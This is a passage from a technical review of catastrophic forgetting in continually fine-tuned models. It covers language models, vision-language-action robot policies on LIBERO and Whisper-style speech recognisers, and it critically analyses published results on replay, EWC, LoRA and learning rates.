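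The learning rate also affects forgetting in practice. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to select and call software tools. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, the model scored only 1.0 point lower on the new task and retained 9.3 points more of its earlier abilities. They found the same pattern in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, so limited capacity alone doesn't seem to explain the losses. Most of the decline was on tests that required a written answer, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. This is also consistent with knowledge surviving after the output has changed.

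Some tasks still required a trade-off. On questions from the American bar examination, the best balance was a gain of 23.3 points and a loss of 9.9 points elsewhere. When Joshi and colleagues limited the loss to 2 points, the gain fell to 7.3. Their findings also matter for the overtraining results, because Springer and colleagues chose learning rates by performance on the new task. Choosing them for retention as well might hide or delay some of the overtraining in OLMo-1B.

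### Size against the amount of pretraining

The table compares the models in these studies by tokens per parameter, using rounded model sizes. It also includes Llama 3, an open model from Meta, as an example of recent practice.

| Model | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter | Overtraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 7B | 7 billion | 3 trillion | 430 | None seen |
| Llama 3, 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | Not tested |
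| OLMo, 1B | 1 billion | 2.5 trillion | 2,500 | Begins about here |
| Springer and colleagues' small model | 30 million | 128 billion | 4,300 | On several tasks |
| *Forgetting in Language Models*, small model | 6 million | 100 billion | 17,000 | Severe |

The figures are consistent with a threshold that depends on tokens per parameter. If that threshold were the same for models of every size, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo would start to overtrain at about 17.5 trillion tokens, nearly six times as many as it was trained on. But the studies used different data, schedules and tests, and the work on learning rates suggests that any threshold would also depend on the training recipe.

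In the image classifiers that Ramasesh and colleagues studied, larger models and more pretraining both reduced forgetting. In language models the two can work against each other, because adding parameters leaves more spare capacity and training on more text uses it up. A model that grows along with its training data, as frontier models have tended to, may avoid running out of spare capacity. The risk is greatest for a small model trained for a very long time so that it will be cheap to run.

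The image classifiers may not have trained long enough to reach this point. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found that longer pretraining made the fine-tuning of small vision models more stable, so small disturbances were less likely to lead training to a different solution. In a reproduction of BERT and in OLMo, longer pretraining could make fine-tuning less stable. Stability isn't the same as retention, but this difference between vision and language models matches the results on forgetting.

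Testing whether an overtrained model forgets more than one trained from scratch would require comparing models pretrained on different numbers of tokens per parameter with a from-scratch model of the same size, after training them all on the same sequence of tasks.

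## Robot control models with and without pretraining

Scialom and colleagues tried to compare pretrained and random starting weights in a 3-billion-parameter language model, but the random-weight version hardly learned its tasks. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, released in March 2026, ran a similar comparison on a robot-control model of about the same size. Its random-weight version learned enough for forgetting to be measured.

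The study tested two vision-language-action models (VLAs) of about 3 billion parameters each, Pi0 from the company Physical Intelligence and GR00T N1.5 from Nvidia. VLAs take camera images and a written instruction and output movements for a robot arm. Developers usually start with a model pretrained on images and text, then train it on recordings of many robots performing many tasks.

The title overstates the results. The VLAs forgot almost nothing when they replayed a fifth of the earlier data, but they forgot most of what they had learned when they replayed none. Pretraining helped the models learn and reduced the amount of replay they needed.

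### The LIBERO tasks and negative backward transfer

The experiments use simulated tasks from *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), which were designed for studying sequential learning in robots. Each of the four suites has ten tasks, with about 50 human demonstrations per task for the model to imitate.

| Suite | What changes between tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Where the target bowl stands | Move the bowl beside the ramekin to the plate |
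| Object | Which item to pick up | Put the ketchup in the basket |
| Goal | What to do with the same objects | Open the cabinet's middle drawer |
| LIBERO-10 | Scene, objects and actions | Turn on the stove and put a coffee pot on it |

The instruction identifies the task, so the setting resembles task-incremental learning, except that all tasks share one output.

The study measures forgetting by negative backward transfer (NBT), which is backward transfer with the sign reversed and averaged over every later stage instead of taken only at the end. In the notation of the accuracy matrix, the NBT of task $k$ in a sequence of $K$ tasks is

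$$\text{NBT}_k = \frac{1}{K-k}\sum_{\tau=k+1}^{K}\left(R_{k,k} - R_{\tau,k}\right)$$

and the reported figure is the average over tasks. Suppose a robot succeeds 90 per cent of the time on a task when it first learns it, then 80, 40 and 0 per cent after the next three tasks. The NBT for that task is (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3, or 0.5, although the robot has lost the skill entirely by the end.

The study's success rates appear to be measured just after the model learned each task, not at the end of the sequence. Without replay, GR00T has a success rate of 96 per cent on the Object suite and an NBT of 0.75, and a model that forgot that much could not still have a 96 per cent success rate at the end of the sequence.

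### Replaying a fifth of the data

The main experiment kept 1,000 moments of demonstration per task for replay, or about 20 per cent of the data. These made up half of each training batch, so replay's share of the training was much larger than its share of the data, as it also was late in the text experiments with T0. The table averages the results over all four suites.

| Model | Parameters | Success when learned (%) | NBT |
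|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5, pretrained | 3 billion | 91.9 | 0.03 |
| Pi0, pretrained | 3 billion | 76.8 | −0.02 |
| Diffusion policy, from scratch | 26 million | 69.6 | 0.13 |
| Small transformer, from scratch | 15 million | 58.5 | 0.25 |
| Small vision transformer, from scratch | 15 million | 50.8 | 0.19 |

The VLAs learned more and forgot less than the small models, so their low forgetting doesn't come from a failure to learn. But the two groups also differ in size and training, so we can't attribute the difference to pretraining alone. The gap in forgetting varied between suites. On the Object suite, the diffusion policy had an NBT of 0.025, close to GR00T's 0.019.

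### One architecture, three starting points

To isolate the effect of pretraining, the team trained Pi0 from three sets of starting weights. The first came from full pretraining, including on robot data. The second came from only the image-and-text pretraining of PaliGemma, the vision-language model inside Pi0. The third was random. The table gives averages over the Spatial, Object and Goal suites with 20 per cent replay, and the last two columns show the Goal suite alone.

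| Starting weights | Success when learned (%) | NBT | Success, Goal only (%) | NBT, Goal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, text and robot data | 86.3 | −0.03 | 78.2 | −0.10 |
| Images and text only | 89.9 | 0.02 | 83.2 | 0.03 |
| Random | 65.5 | −0.04 | 74.2 | −0.01 |

All three versions forgot almost nothing. With this much replay, pretraining helped the models learn but wasn't the reason they forgot so little. The Goal suite is the fairest test because the random-weight model learned nearly as well there as the fully pretrained one and still didn't forget. The study doesn't report variation between runs for this comparison, so differences of a few hundredths in NBT mean little.

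Model size may explain some of the low forgetting, since larger Pi0 variants trained from scratch also forgot less. However, the team doesn't report how well those variants learned.

*Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) points out that VLA developers often include standard benchmarks in their robot pretraining data, so a model that seems to retain a skill may be reactivating one it had memorised before the sequence began. The version in the middle row of the table started from PaliGemma and had no robot pretraining, yet it learned as well as the fully pretrained version and forgot as little. Overlap with robot data therefore can't explain the result at this replay size.

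Pretraining on robot tasks doesn't always help either. Liu and colleagues pretrained small policies on 90 short LIBERO tasks, then trained them on the ten long tasks in sequence, and found that they could do worse than policies trained from scratch. This may be because the pretraining data came from one simulator and one set of demonstrations, while PaliGemma was pretrained on far more varied images and text.

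### Smaller replay buffers

Pretraining's advantage in forgetting appears when fewer moments are stored for replay. Across the three versions of Pi0, the gap in NBT between the pretrained and random-weight models widened as the store got smaller. With only 10 stored moments per task on the Object suite, all three forgot a lot, but the fully pretrained version could still perform some of the earlier tasks part of the time.

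The next table shows NBT for the VLAs and the small models, averaged over the Spatial, Object and Goal suites.

| Model | 1,000 moments per task (about 20%) | 100 (about 2%) | 10 (about 0.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Diffusion policy | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Small transformer | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Small vision transformer | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.60 |

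At 2 per cent, the VLAs forgot between a quarter and two fifths as much as the small models. At 0.2 per cent, the difference in NBT mostly disappeared, though the VLAs had reached higher success when they learned the tasks. Pi0 lost about 70 per cent of that success and GR00T about 80 per cent, while each small model lost more than 90 per cent.

LIBERO-10, the most varied suite, was harder. With 2 per cent replay, GR00T's NBT was 0.53, higher than the small transformer's 0.38. But GR00T had reached 85 per cent success on the tasks and the small transformer only 40 per cent, so GR00T lost about three fifths of its performance and the small transformer nearly all of it. With 0.2 per cent replay, every model lost about nine tenths of its performance.

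### Training without replay

The result that most limits the claim came when the team removed replay and trained both VLAs on each task in turn, with and without EWC.

| Model | Method | Object: success when learned (%) | Object: NBT | LIBERO-10: success when learned (%) | LIBERO-10: NBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0 | Sequential fine-tuning | 91.0 | 0.70 | 64.4 | 0.56 |
| Pi0 | EWC | 91.0 | 0.61 | 62.2 | 0.54 |
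| Pi0 | 20% replay | 89.8 | −0.01 | 58.6 | −0.07 |
| GR00T | Sequential fine-tuning | 96.4 | 0.75 | 85.2 | 0.76 |
| GR00T | EWC | 82.6 | 0.77 | 81.6 | 0.73 |
| GR00T | 20% replay | 96.2 | 0.00 | 83.6 | 0.08 |

EWC barely helped, and on the Object suite it made GR00T learn less without reducing its forgetting. In the original LIBERO experiments, a small from-scratch network trained without replay had an NBT of 0.76 on the Object suite, about the same as the VLAs. The training setups differed, but these results give no sign that pretraining alone protects earlier tasks. The study doesn't report results for a randomly initialized Pi0 trained without replay, which would test this directly.

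Only GR00T's action head, the part that produces movements, could change, so all of its forgetting must have happened there. In the image experiments, frozen features worked well because the classifier stored a separate summary for each class. GR00T instead has one action head for all its tasks, and each new task overwrites it.

Other models forgot just as much. In *Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a model that predicts both upcoming camera images and the robot's movements, built on a pretrained video generator. Its average NBT over the four LIBERO suites was 0.80 with sequential fine-tuning, 0.79 with EWC and 0.67 with LoRA, which also learned the tasks less well. Replaying 20 demonstrations per earlier task reduced it to about zero. In *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* (2026), sequential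 tuning on ten LIBERO tasks led to average forgetting of 76.8 points. That average seems to include the last task, which the model had no chance to forget. Without that task, it would be about 85.

Results on real robots were similar. Zhu and colleagues trained π0.5, a successor to Pi0, on five tasks for one arm, such as hanging a cup and folding a towel, and separately on five tasks for two arms. They scored each attempt from 0 to 100, with partial credit. Under sequential fine-tuning, scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 81 points in the one-arm sequence and 69 in the two-arm one. With replay, they rose by 1.5 and 1.9 points. Replay also led to a higher final average than training on all the tasks together for the same number of steps, 97 against about 83.

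In the one-arm sequence, keeping a tenth of the original stored data still prevented forgetting, and keeping a hundredth led to a loss of only 9 points. How often the model saw replayed examples mattered more. Reducing them from 20 to 5 per cent of batches led to a loss of 21 points.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that VLAs forget more on real data than simulation studies suggested. This conclusion is only partly fair, because the low forgetting reported in simulation came with replay, and π0.5 also forgot nothing with replay. Their stronger criticism is that earlier studies scaled the robot's movements using statistics from the whole task sequence, which gives the model information about tasks it hasn't reached. Zhu and colleagues instead used the first task's statistics throughout. They didn't train a model from scratch, so their results can't show whether pretraining reduced forgetting.

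### Replay protects the scenes it contains

Replay may protect only a narrow version of each skill, even when it seems to prevent forgetting. Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, repeated the Pi0 experiment with 1,000 stored frames per task and confirmed the original result, with an NBT between −0.04 and 0.03 on the four suites. They then tested the same models on the same tasks with changed backgrounds, lighting, camera angles, object layouts, robot starting positions, instruction wording or sensor noise.

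In the changed scenes, average NBT was 0.40 on the Spatial suite, 0.48 on Object, 0.42 on Goal and 0.16 on LIBERO-10. Success often fell to about zero after one or two more tasks. The model had never trained on those scenes, so this was a loss of generalisation. The replayed examples couldn't preserve it because they all came from the standard scenes. Ruiz and colleagues tested one model with one random seed and had no from-scratch comparison, and a small model trained from scratch might never have coped with the changed scenes.

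### Which parts of the model forget

The March 2026 team also looked at where in Pi0 the forgetting happens. They stored only 10 moments per task so that the model would forget a lot. They saved the model after task $k$ and again after task $k+1$, then combined the vision-language backbone from one copy with the action head from the other and tested the hybrid on task $k$.

Both hybrids did worse than the model saved after task $k$ and better than the one saved after task $k+1$, so both parts contributed to the forgetting. Swapping in the newer backbone lowered performance more than swapping in the newer action head on all four suites. The drop was largest on LIBERO-10, where the scenes vary most. On the Object suite, where every task is to pick something up and put it in a basket, swapping in the newer action head made little difference.

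But a hybrid can also fail because its parts never trained together. If the backbone now represents a scene differently, an older action head may produce the wrong actions even though the information it needs is still there. The result also depends on which parts could change during training. In Pi0, only the vision encoder trained in full, which may have made the backbone the larger source of forgetting. GR00T's backbone was frozen, and GR00T forgot at least as much as Pi0.

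Other measurements suggest that forgetting occurs mainly in action generation. Ruiz and colleagues found that Pi0's vision encoder represented old tasks almost as before, while the activations in its action head changed most in the altered scenes. After sequential training, Fang and colleagues' video-based model could still generate plausible video of an old task, but the movements it generated no longer accomplished the task.

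### Fast relearning

A model that fails at an old task might still retain much of what it needs to do that task. One way to check is to retrain it on the task and measure how much time the earlier learning saves. Ebbinghaus used this method to study human memory, and Hetherington and Seidenberg applied it to neural networks in 1989, according to *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* (2021).

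The VLA team started with the backbone from after task $k+1$, retrained the model on all the data for task $k$, and counted the steps until it regained its earlier peak. The table shows those steps as a percentage of the original training.

| Suite | Pi0 | Small transformer from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 6.6 | 136 |
| Object | 6.7 | 180 |
| Goal | 6.2 | 33 |
| LIBERO-10 | 10.5 | 187 |

The team concludes that Pi0 keeps the relevant knowledge while the small model loses it. Pi0 might instead just learn quickly, but the team reports that it relearned the task significantly faster than it first learned it, which is some evidence against that explanation.

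However, Pi0 also gained general experience between the two attempts. By the time it relearned task $k$, it had trained longer on the same simulated arm and cameras, and on tasks with much the same movements and objects. It might therefore have learned any task in the suite faster, even one it had never seen.

A control would train one copy of the model on task $k$ and another on a different task from the same suite for the same number of steps. Both copies would then train on the same later tasks until they performed equally badly on task $k$, and finally on task $k$ itself. If the first copy learned task $k$ faster, the difference in speed would measure what it had retained.

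Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, ran a test of this kind on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen language model, using invented facts that each linked a name to an answer. One copy of the model learned the correct fact, while a matched copy saw the same names and possible answers but never the link between them. Both then trained on the same stream of other facts. The first copy relearned the fact faster in all three runs, but this saved only about 18 per cent of the updates needed to learn an unfamiliar fact. It had also only partly forgotten the fact, so it still had a small advantage when relearning began.

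A saving of 18 per cent is far below the roughly 90 per cent implied by Pi0's figures. The smaller figure doesn't carry over directly, because robot skills and single facts may behave very differently. But it shows that a model can retain a measurable part of what it learned without retaining most of it, and that much of Pi0's relearning speed could come from general familiarity. Attributing that speed to pretraining would also require a relearning test on the random-weight Pi0, since the small transformer differs from Pi0 in too many ways.

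Ruiz and colleagues found another kind of evidence that information survives by training linear models to read the positions of the gripper and the target object from Pi0's activations. A linear model trained on standard scenes failed on the changed ones, but one trained on the changed scenes recovered much of the position information. Pi0 therefore still represented the positions, but in a form that the first linear model couldn't read. Locating objects is a general visual ability, though, so this result doesn't show that Pi0 remembered how to do the task.

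### Learning by trial and error

All the experiments so far trained models to imitate demonstrations. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning instead in *Simple Recipe Works* and found almost no forgetting, even without replay. They trained OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA with 7 billion parameters, on five tasks from each of three LIBERO suites. The model attempted each task repeatedly and received a reward only when it succeeded, and its LoRA weights were updated using its own recent attempts.

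| Suite | Success before the sequence (%) | Success at the end (%) | NBT | Joint training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 56.9 | 81.2 | 0.00 | 85.8 |
| Object | 55.6 | 93.2 | 0.01 | 95.7 |
| Long tasks | 83.0 | 89.8 | −0.02 | 90.5 |

Here NBT compares each task's score when learned with its score at the end. Success rose by 3 to 6 points on five tasks in each suite that the model never trained on. The model also forgot little over a sequence of 30 tasks. EWC didn't noticeably improve retention, and final success with EWC on the Spatial suite was only 66.1 per cent.

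To find the cause, Hu and colleagues removed one component at a time on the Spatial suite. The third column below is not in their table but follows from final success and NBT through the identity that links accuracy, learning and forgetting.

| Version | Success at the end (%) | Success when learned (%) | NBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.2 | 81 | 0.00 |
| Imitation instead of reinforcement learning | 29.9 | 93 | 0.79 |
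| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 7.3 | 40 | 0.41 |
| Network of 12 million parameters | 13.1 | 22 | 0.11 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that all three ingredients are necessary. The evidence is strongest for reinforcement learning, because the model trained by imitation learned the tasks very well and then forgot them. At the start of the sequence, the full fine-tuning version succeeded 57 per cent of the time and the small network 67 per cent, but both scored worse on each task after training on it. Their training seems to have broken down, so their results are weak evidence of how well a working model retains its skills. The small network had also practised on 30 demonstrations and differed in architecture as well as size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

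A plausible explanation for the difference between imitation and reinforcement learning is that imitation raises the probability of the demonstrator's movements, however unlikely the model was to make them. Reinforcement learning only adjusts the probability of movements the model already tries, so the model's behaviour changes gradually.

Hu and colleagues also argue that large models have more room for harmless changes. They measured how much the new task's gradient $g$ overlaps with the weights that matter to the pretraining tasks:

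$$E = \frac{\sum_d f_d\, g_d^2}{\sum_d g_d^2}$$

Here $f_d$ is the importance of weight $d$, estimated as in EWC. The overlap was 0.02 for the large model and 0.16 for the small one. But $f$ was rescaled in each model so that its largest value was 1, so a few extremely important weights in the large model would make its average look low.

Their results suggest that the rank of LoRA's updates doesn't explain why it forgets less. With a rank of 512, LoRA's weight changes had about the same average effective rank as those from full fine-tuning, but its NBT was 0.01 instead of 0.41. LoRA's total weight change was about ten times smaller, which fits the curvature bound, where forgetting grows with the distance the weights move.

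The recipe also needs a model that can already do the task some of the time. Hu and colleagues first trained the base models on a few demonstrations from each benchmark, then chose tasks with moderate starting success. The sequence therefore improved partly learned skills, whereas in the imitation studies the model also had to learn tasks it might at first fail at completely.

Reinforcement learning may not prevent forgetting on less familiar material. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) tested vision-language models trained with reinforcement learning on a sequence of recent reasoning datasets and found that they forgot severely. The paper suggests that older benchmarks hide forgetting because the models may have seen the data in pretraining.

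## Speech recognisers taught new languages and domains

In the robot study, the team isolated the effect of pretraining by training one model on the same tasks from both pretrained and random weights. A short literature search found no speech recognition study that makes this comparison. Many studies teach new languages to pretrained recognisers, and a few train recognisers from scratch on one dataset after another. Both kinds of recogniser can forget most of what they learned earlier under sequential fine-tuning, and the results so far don't show that pretraining reduces this forgetting.

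### How recognisers learn and how they fail

A speech recogniser turns recorded speech into text. OpenAI trained its Whisper models on 680,000 hours of transcribed recordings, and they can transcribe 99 languages. Whisper's encoder converts sound into internal features. Its decoder is given a token that names the language, then writes the transcript one token at a time, as a language model does. During pretraining, wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM learned to fill in hidden stretches of sound in recordings without transcripts. They have only an encoder, so they can't produce text until someone adds an output layer and trains it on transcribed speech.

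The usual score is the word error rate (WER):

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of wrong words, $D$ the number missing, $I$ the number inserted, and $N$ the number of words spoken. If someone says "turn the lights off in the hall" and the model writes "turn lights of in the hall", one word is missing and one is wrong, so the WER is 2/7, or 29 per cent. A model that writes ten wrong words for a four-word sentence scores 250 per cent. For Chinese and Japanese, where word boundaries are unclear, researchers count characters instead.

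Forgetting appears as a rise in word error rate (WER) on earlier languages or domains. Studies of pretrained recognisers usually count everything the model could already transcribe as the first task, as *CGaLore* (2026) does in its formal statement of the problem. Most of the evidence on these models is therefore about forgetting what they learned in pretraining. The setting resembles task-incremental learning if the user tells the model which language a recording is in, and is closer to class-incremental learning if the model must identify the language itself.

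### Ten new languages in a row

In *CL-MASR*, Della Libera, Mousavi and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark from Common Voice, a public collection of recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud. The benchmark has ten base languages, including English, Chinese and Russian, and ten new ones that Whisper can't transcribe, such as Kinyarwanda, Esperanto and Abkhaz. Each new language has 5 to 10 hours of training speech.

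The team tested Whisper large-v2, with about 1.55 billion parameters, and a 367-million-parameter recogniser built on WavLM. They first trained the WavLM-based recogniser on the ten base languages for 20 passes, then trained both models for two passes on each new language in turn. Whisper's encoder stayed frozen, so all of its forgetting happened in the decoder. At test time, the team gave Whisper the correct language token.

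They compared ten methods, six of which are in the table. Memory aware synapses (MAS) is a penalty like EWC that measures a weight's importance by how strongly it affects the model's output. Replay mixes in 10 per cent of the data from each earlier task, and A-GEM uses the same stored data to correct gradients that would harm earlier tasks. Progressive networks freeze the model and add new layers for each language. All figures are percentages or percentage points after the tenth new language, with the base languages counted as one task. The "when learned" figures aren't in the paper but are derived from the other two figures, using the identity linking final score, learning and forgetting.

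| Method | Whisper: WER when learned | Whisper: rise in WER | Whisper: final WER | WavLM: WER when learned | WavLM: rise in WER | WavLM: final WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 41.3 | 71.8 | 106.5 | 51.8 | 53.3 | 100.2 |
| EWC | 41.1 | 78.6 | 112.5 | 52.5 | 52.0 | 99.8 |
| MAS | 80.2 | 1.1 | 81.2 | 91.2 | 6.2 | 96.9 |
| A-GEM | 45.2 | 57.1 | 97.1 | 93.1 | −20.4 | 74.6 |
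| Replay | 44.3 | 13.8 | 56.9 | 54.1 | 9.2 | 62.5 |
| Progressive networks | 48.0 | 0 | 48.0 | 72.8 | 0 | 72.8 |

Both models lost the earlier languages under sequential fine-tuning. After training on Kinyarwanda, the first new language, Whisper's average WER on the base languages had already risen from 11.6 to about 149 per cent, and the WavLM model's from 38.6 to about 109. EWC did no better, but this was a weak test of it because the penalty covered only the most recent task. Whisper's original training data also isn't public, so the team had to estimate each weight's importance from base-language samples.

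MAS limited Whisper's rise in WER to 1.1 points, but the model learned the new languages very badly. A-GEM improved the WavLM model's earlier languages by 20 points, but only because the model had barely learned them. Progressive networks had the lowest final WER with Whisper, another success for frozen pretrained features, although the method requires knowing the language of each recording.

The larger model did not clearly forget less. The team repeated the sequence with the smallest Whisper model in ten random language orders. By the end, fine-tuning had raised its WER on earlier tasks by 65 points, compared with 72 for the large model. With replay, the increases were 12 and 14 points. The smallest model started with a WER of 47.0 per cent on the base languages, so it had less accuracy to lose.

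In another test, the team trained the WavLM model on the base languages for only 2 passes instead of 20, and it forgot much less after the first new language. They attribute the heavier forgetting after 20 passes to the usual imbalance between long initial training and short later training. But the 2-pass model was also worse overall, so it too had less performance to lose.

Pham, Niehues and Waibel (2022), in *Towards continually learning new languages*, saw a similar collapse. Their recogniser combined an encoder from XLSR-53, a multilingual version of wav2vec 2.0, with a decoder from the multilingual text model mBART50. It learned ten languages together and then sixteen more. Plain fine-tuning on the sixteen raised WER on the first ten to over 100 per cent, even though pretraining had already covered the new languages.

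To reduce forgetting, Pham and colleagues gave each language a small set of its own weights and applied EWC to the shared weights. WER on the first ten languages then rose only from 7.7 to 8.4 per cent. When the sixteen languages arrived in three groups instead, it rose to 8.1, 9.8 and 11.7 per cent. By the EWC measure, about 75 per cent of the weights were important after the initial training and 99 per cent after the first new group. Pham and colleagues suggest that the network was running out of free weights, much like the small language models pretrained close to their capacity.

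A self-supervised encoder can also forget when its pretraining continues on speech without transcripts. *An Adapter Based Pre-Training for Efficient and Scalable Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (2021) continued pretraining an English wav2vec 2.0 model on other languages, and the model's English word error rate after fine-tuning rose. Adding small modules for each language prevented this loss, but the model then learned the new language less well. Cossu and colleagues had more encouraging results on text and images, where self-supervised models forgot little when their pretraining continued.

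### Adding one language to Whisper

Qian, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Learn and Don't Forget*, studied a simpler case, in which Whisper large-v3 learns one new language from 8 to 12 hours of read speech. They tried full fine-tuning, EWC, LoRA, training only the language token's vector, and training 20 extra vectors (a soft prompt) placed before the decoder's input. The table gives WER after training on Irish. The speech comes from FLEURS, a set of the same kind of read sentences in 102 languages.

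| Method | Share of weights trained | Irish | English | Spanish | Welsh | Occitan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 110.4 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 27.5 | 64.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | All | 43.7 | 6.1 | 4.1 | 96.8 | 79.8 |
| EWC protecting English | All | 46.7 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 78.7 | 71.5 |
| EWC protecting Welsh | All | 47.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 66.1 | 71.3 |
| LoRA | 0.13% | 54.8 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
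| Soft prompt | 0.001% | 74.9 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Language token only | 0.00008% | 81.4 | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The last three methods don't change the original weights, so the model forgets none of its old languages as long as the added parameters are switched off for recordings that aren't in Irish. All three learned Irish less well than full fine-tuning, though LoRA came closest. The methods ranked in the same order for Asturian and Sorani Kurdish.

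EWC worked much better here than in the benchmark. It roughly halved the damage to English from other sources and raised Irish WER by only about three points. Welsh WER still more than doubled, even with EWC's penalty set to protect Welsh.

To explain why Welsh suffered most, Qian and colleagues measured how far two languages depend on the same weights. They estimated each weight's importance as in EWC and scaled the importances for each language to add up to one. If $f_i$ and $g_i$ are the importances of weight $i$ for the two languages, the overlap is

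$$\text{overlap} = \sum_i \sqrt{f_i\, g_i}$$

The overlap is 1 if the languages depend on the same weights to the same degree and 0 if no weight matters to both. For example, in a network with two weights, the overlap is 0.6 if the weights' importances are 0.9 and 0.1 for one language and 0.1 and 0.9 for the other. Irish overlapped more with Welsh and Occitan than with English and Spanish, which fits the losses. But Whisper was also much worse at Welsh and Occitan to begin with, probably because its pretraining data included less of them. Poorly learned languages may be easier to forget whatever their overlap, and four languages are too few to separate the two explanations.

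The measured forgetting also depended on the test recordings. English WER rose from 4.1 to 6.1 per cent on FLEURS, but from 3.7 to 8.8 on audiobooks and from 5.6 to 13.0 on a set from Common Voice. The FLEURS recordings resemble the Irish training data in style, which may have hidden some of the forgetting.

Even so, Whisper kept most of its English in this study, while in the benchmark, training on a single new language destroyed its performance on ten old ones. One likely reason is that this study's learning rate was ten times lower (0.00001 against 0.0001). The Whisper versions, new languages and trained layers also differed.

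### Forgetting in the decoder

Kwok, Yip and Chng (2024), in *Continual Learning Optimizations for Auto-regressive Decoder of Multilingual ASR systems*, argue that general methods do poorly on recognisers because their designers had other kinds of network in mind. Working with a frozen Whisper encoder, they changed the training of the decoder in four ways:

1. They used A-GEM's gradient correction on the decoder's layers but not on its token embeddings.
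2. They updated only the embeddings of tokens that occur in the new languages, along with the special tokens.
3. They stopped the model from writing a new language token in the middle of a transcript, where it can cause further errors.
4. They checked the validation error 32 times per pass instead of once, so that the learning rate fell sooner.

Whisper-small was first trained on one new language at a time, then tested on German after learning Interlingua and on English after learning Esperanto. The table gives the word error rate (WER) on the old language, with and without the language of the audio given to the model.

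| Method | German, told | German, not told | English, told | English, not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.0 | 14.0 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 64.8 | 88.4 | 69.0 | 90.6 |
| EWC | 23.8 | 41.1 | 15.6 | 39.9 |
| MAS | 18.3 | 22.0 | 15.6 | 88.9 |
| Replay | 16.7 | 17.2 | 15.6 | 18.3 |
| A-GEM with all four changes | 15.4 | 15.9 | 15.1 | 16.0 |

With MAS, Whisper still transcribed English almost as well as before when told the language, but it failed almost completely when it had to identify the language itself. Kwok and colleagues suggest that an adapted model favours the new language when uncertain. The same bias damages an image classifier's output layer in class-incremental learning, and it means that much of the measured forgetting can come from misidentifying the task.

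They then taught Whisper large-v2 all ten new languages from the benchmark in sequence, without telling it the language at test time. Average WER on the ten pretrained languages was 14.2 per cent with replay and 12.4 per cent with A-GEM and the four changes, and the new languages did about as well. Della Libera and colleagues measured 11.6 per cent for the model before it was taught any new languages, but they told it the language. The method therefore seems to raise WER on the pretrained languages by less than a percentage point on average, but it still stores an hour of speech for every old language.

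The learning rate explains more of the improvement than the method's other parts. When Whisper-small was trained on Esperanto using replay with one validation check per pass, its English error rate rose from 14.6 to 19.7 per cent. Checking 32 times per pass limited the rise to 15.6 per cent, about four fifths less forgetting, with almost no effect on Esperanto. Kwok and colleagues used the frequent checks for every method, so the improvement from 14.2 to 12.4 comes from the other changes.

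Freezing the embeddings of unused tokens further lowered English WER from 15.5% to 15.0%. *A Deafening Silence* traced much of the forgetting in language models to unused tokens.

### Pacific languages and representation drift

Most of the new languages in these studies have relatives in Whisper's training data. Xiao, Mahmudi and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Adaptation for Pacific Indigenous Speech Recognition*, chose more distantly related languages from Vanuatu. Nafsan and Lelepa are Austronesian languages, with 14.8 and 3.6 hours of transcribed speech. Bislama, an English-based creole, has 13.8 hours. All the experiments used Whisper-small.

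Bislama was the easiest, reaching 19.6 per cent WER after ten hours of training data, while Nafsan reached only 47.8. After training on Lelepa, the model was worse at languages it already knew:

| Training on Lelepa | English WER | French WER | Chinese character error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7 | 24.3 | 34.6 |
| LoRA | 18.9 | 27.8 | 36.7 |
| Full fine-tuning | 26.2 | 40.3 | 45.0 |

The paper gives the English figure for LoRA as 21.2 in another table, so the exact size of LoRA's advantage is uncertain.

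The team compared the model's activations before and after training to see where it had changed. They used cosine distance, which is zero when two activations point in the same direction. Most of the change in the encoder was in the later layers for Bislama and Nafsan, but in the early layers for Lelepa, which suggests that the model had to rebuild its basic processing of sound for Lelepa. The decoder hardly changed between its second and tenth layers for Lelepa.

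Xiao and colleagues conclude that linguistic distance causes severe drift and that the drift causes forgetting, but their evidence can't show this. They rescaled each language's drift measurements to run from 0 to 1, so the curves show which layers changed most but not how much the model changed overall. They also didn't vary drift while holding the training data fixed, so they can't isolate its effect on forgetting.

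The sequential experiment trained the model on Nafsan and then on Lelepa. DoRA and O-LoRA are variants of LoRA, and O-LoRA is designed to reduce interference between tasks.

| Method | Nafsan WER when learned | Nafsan WER after Lelepa | Lelepa WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 47.0 | 45.7 | 83.7 |
| LoRA | 53.2 | 84.4 | 68.6 |
| DoRA | 53.6 | 84.8 | 70.8 |
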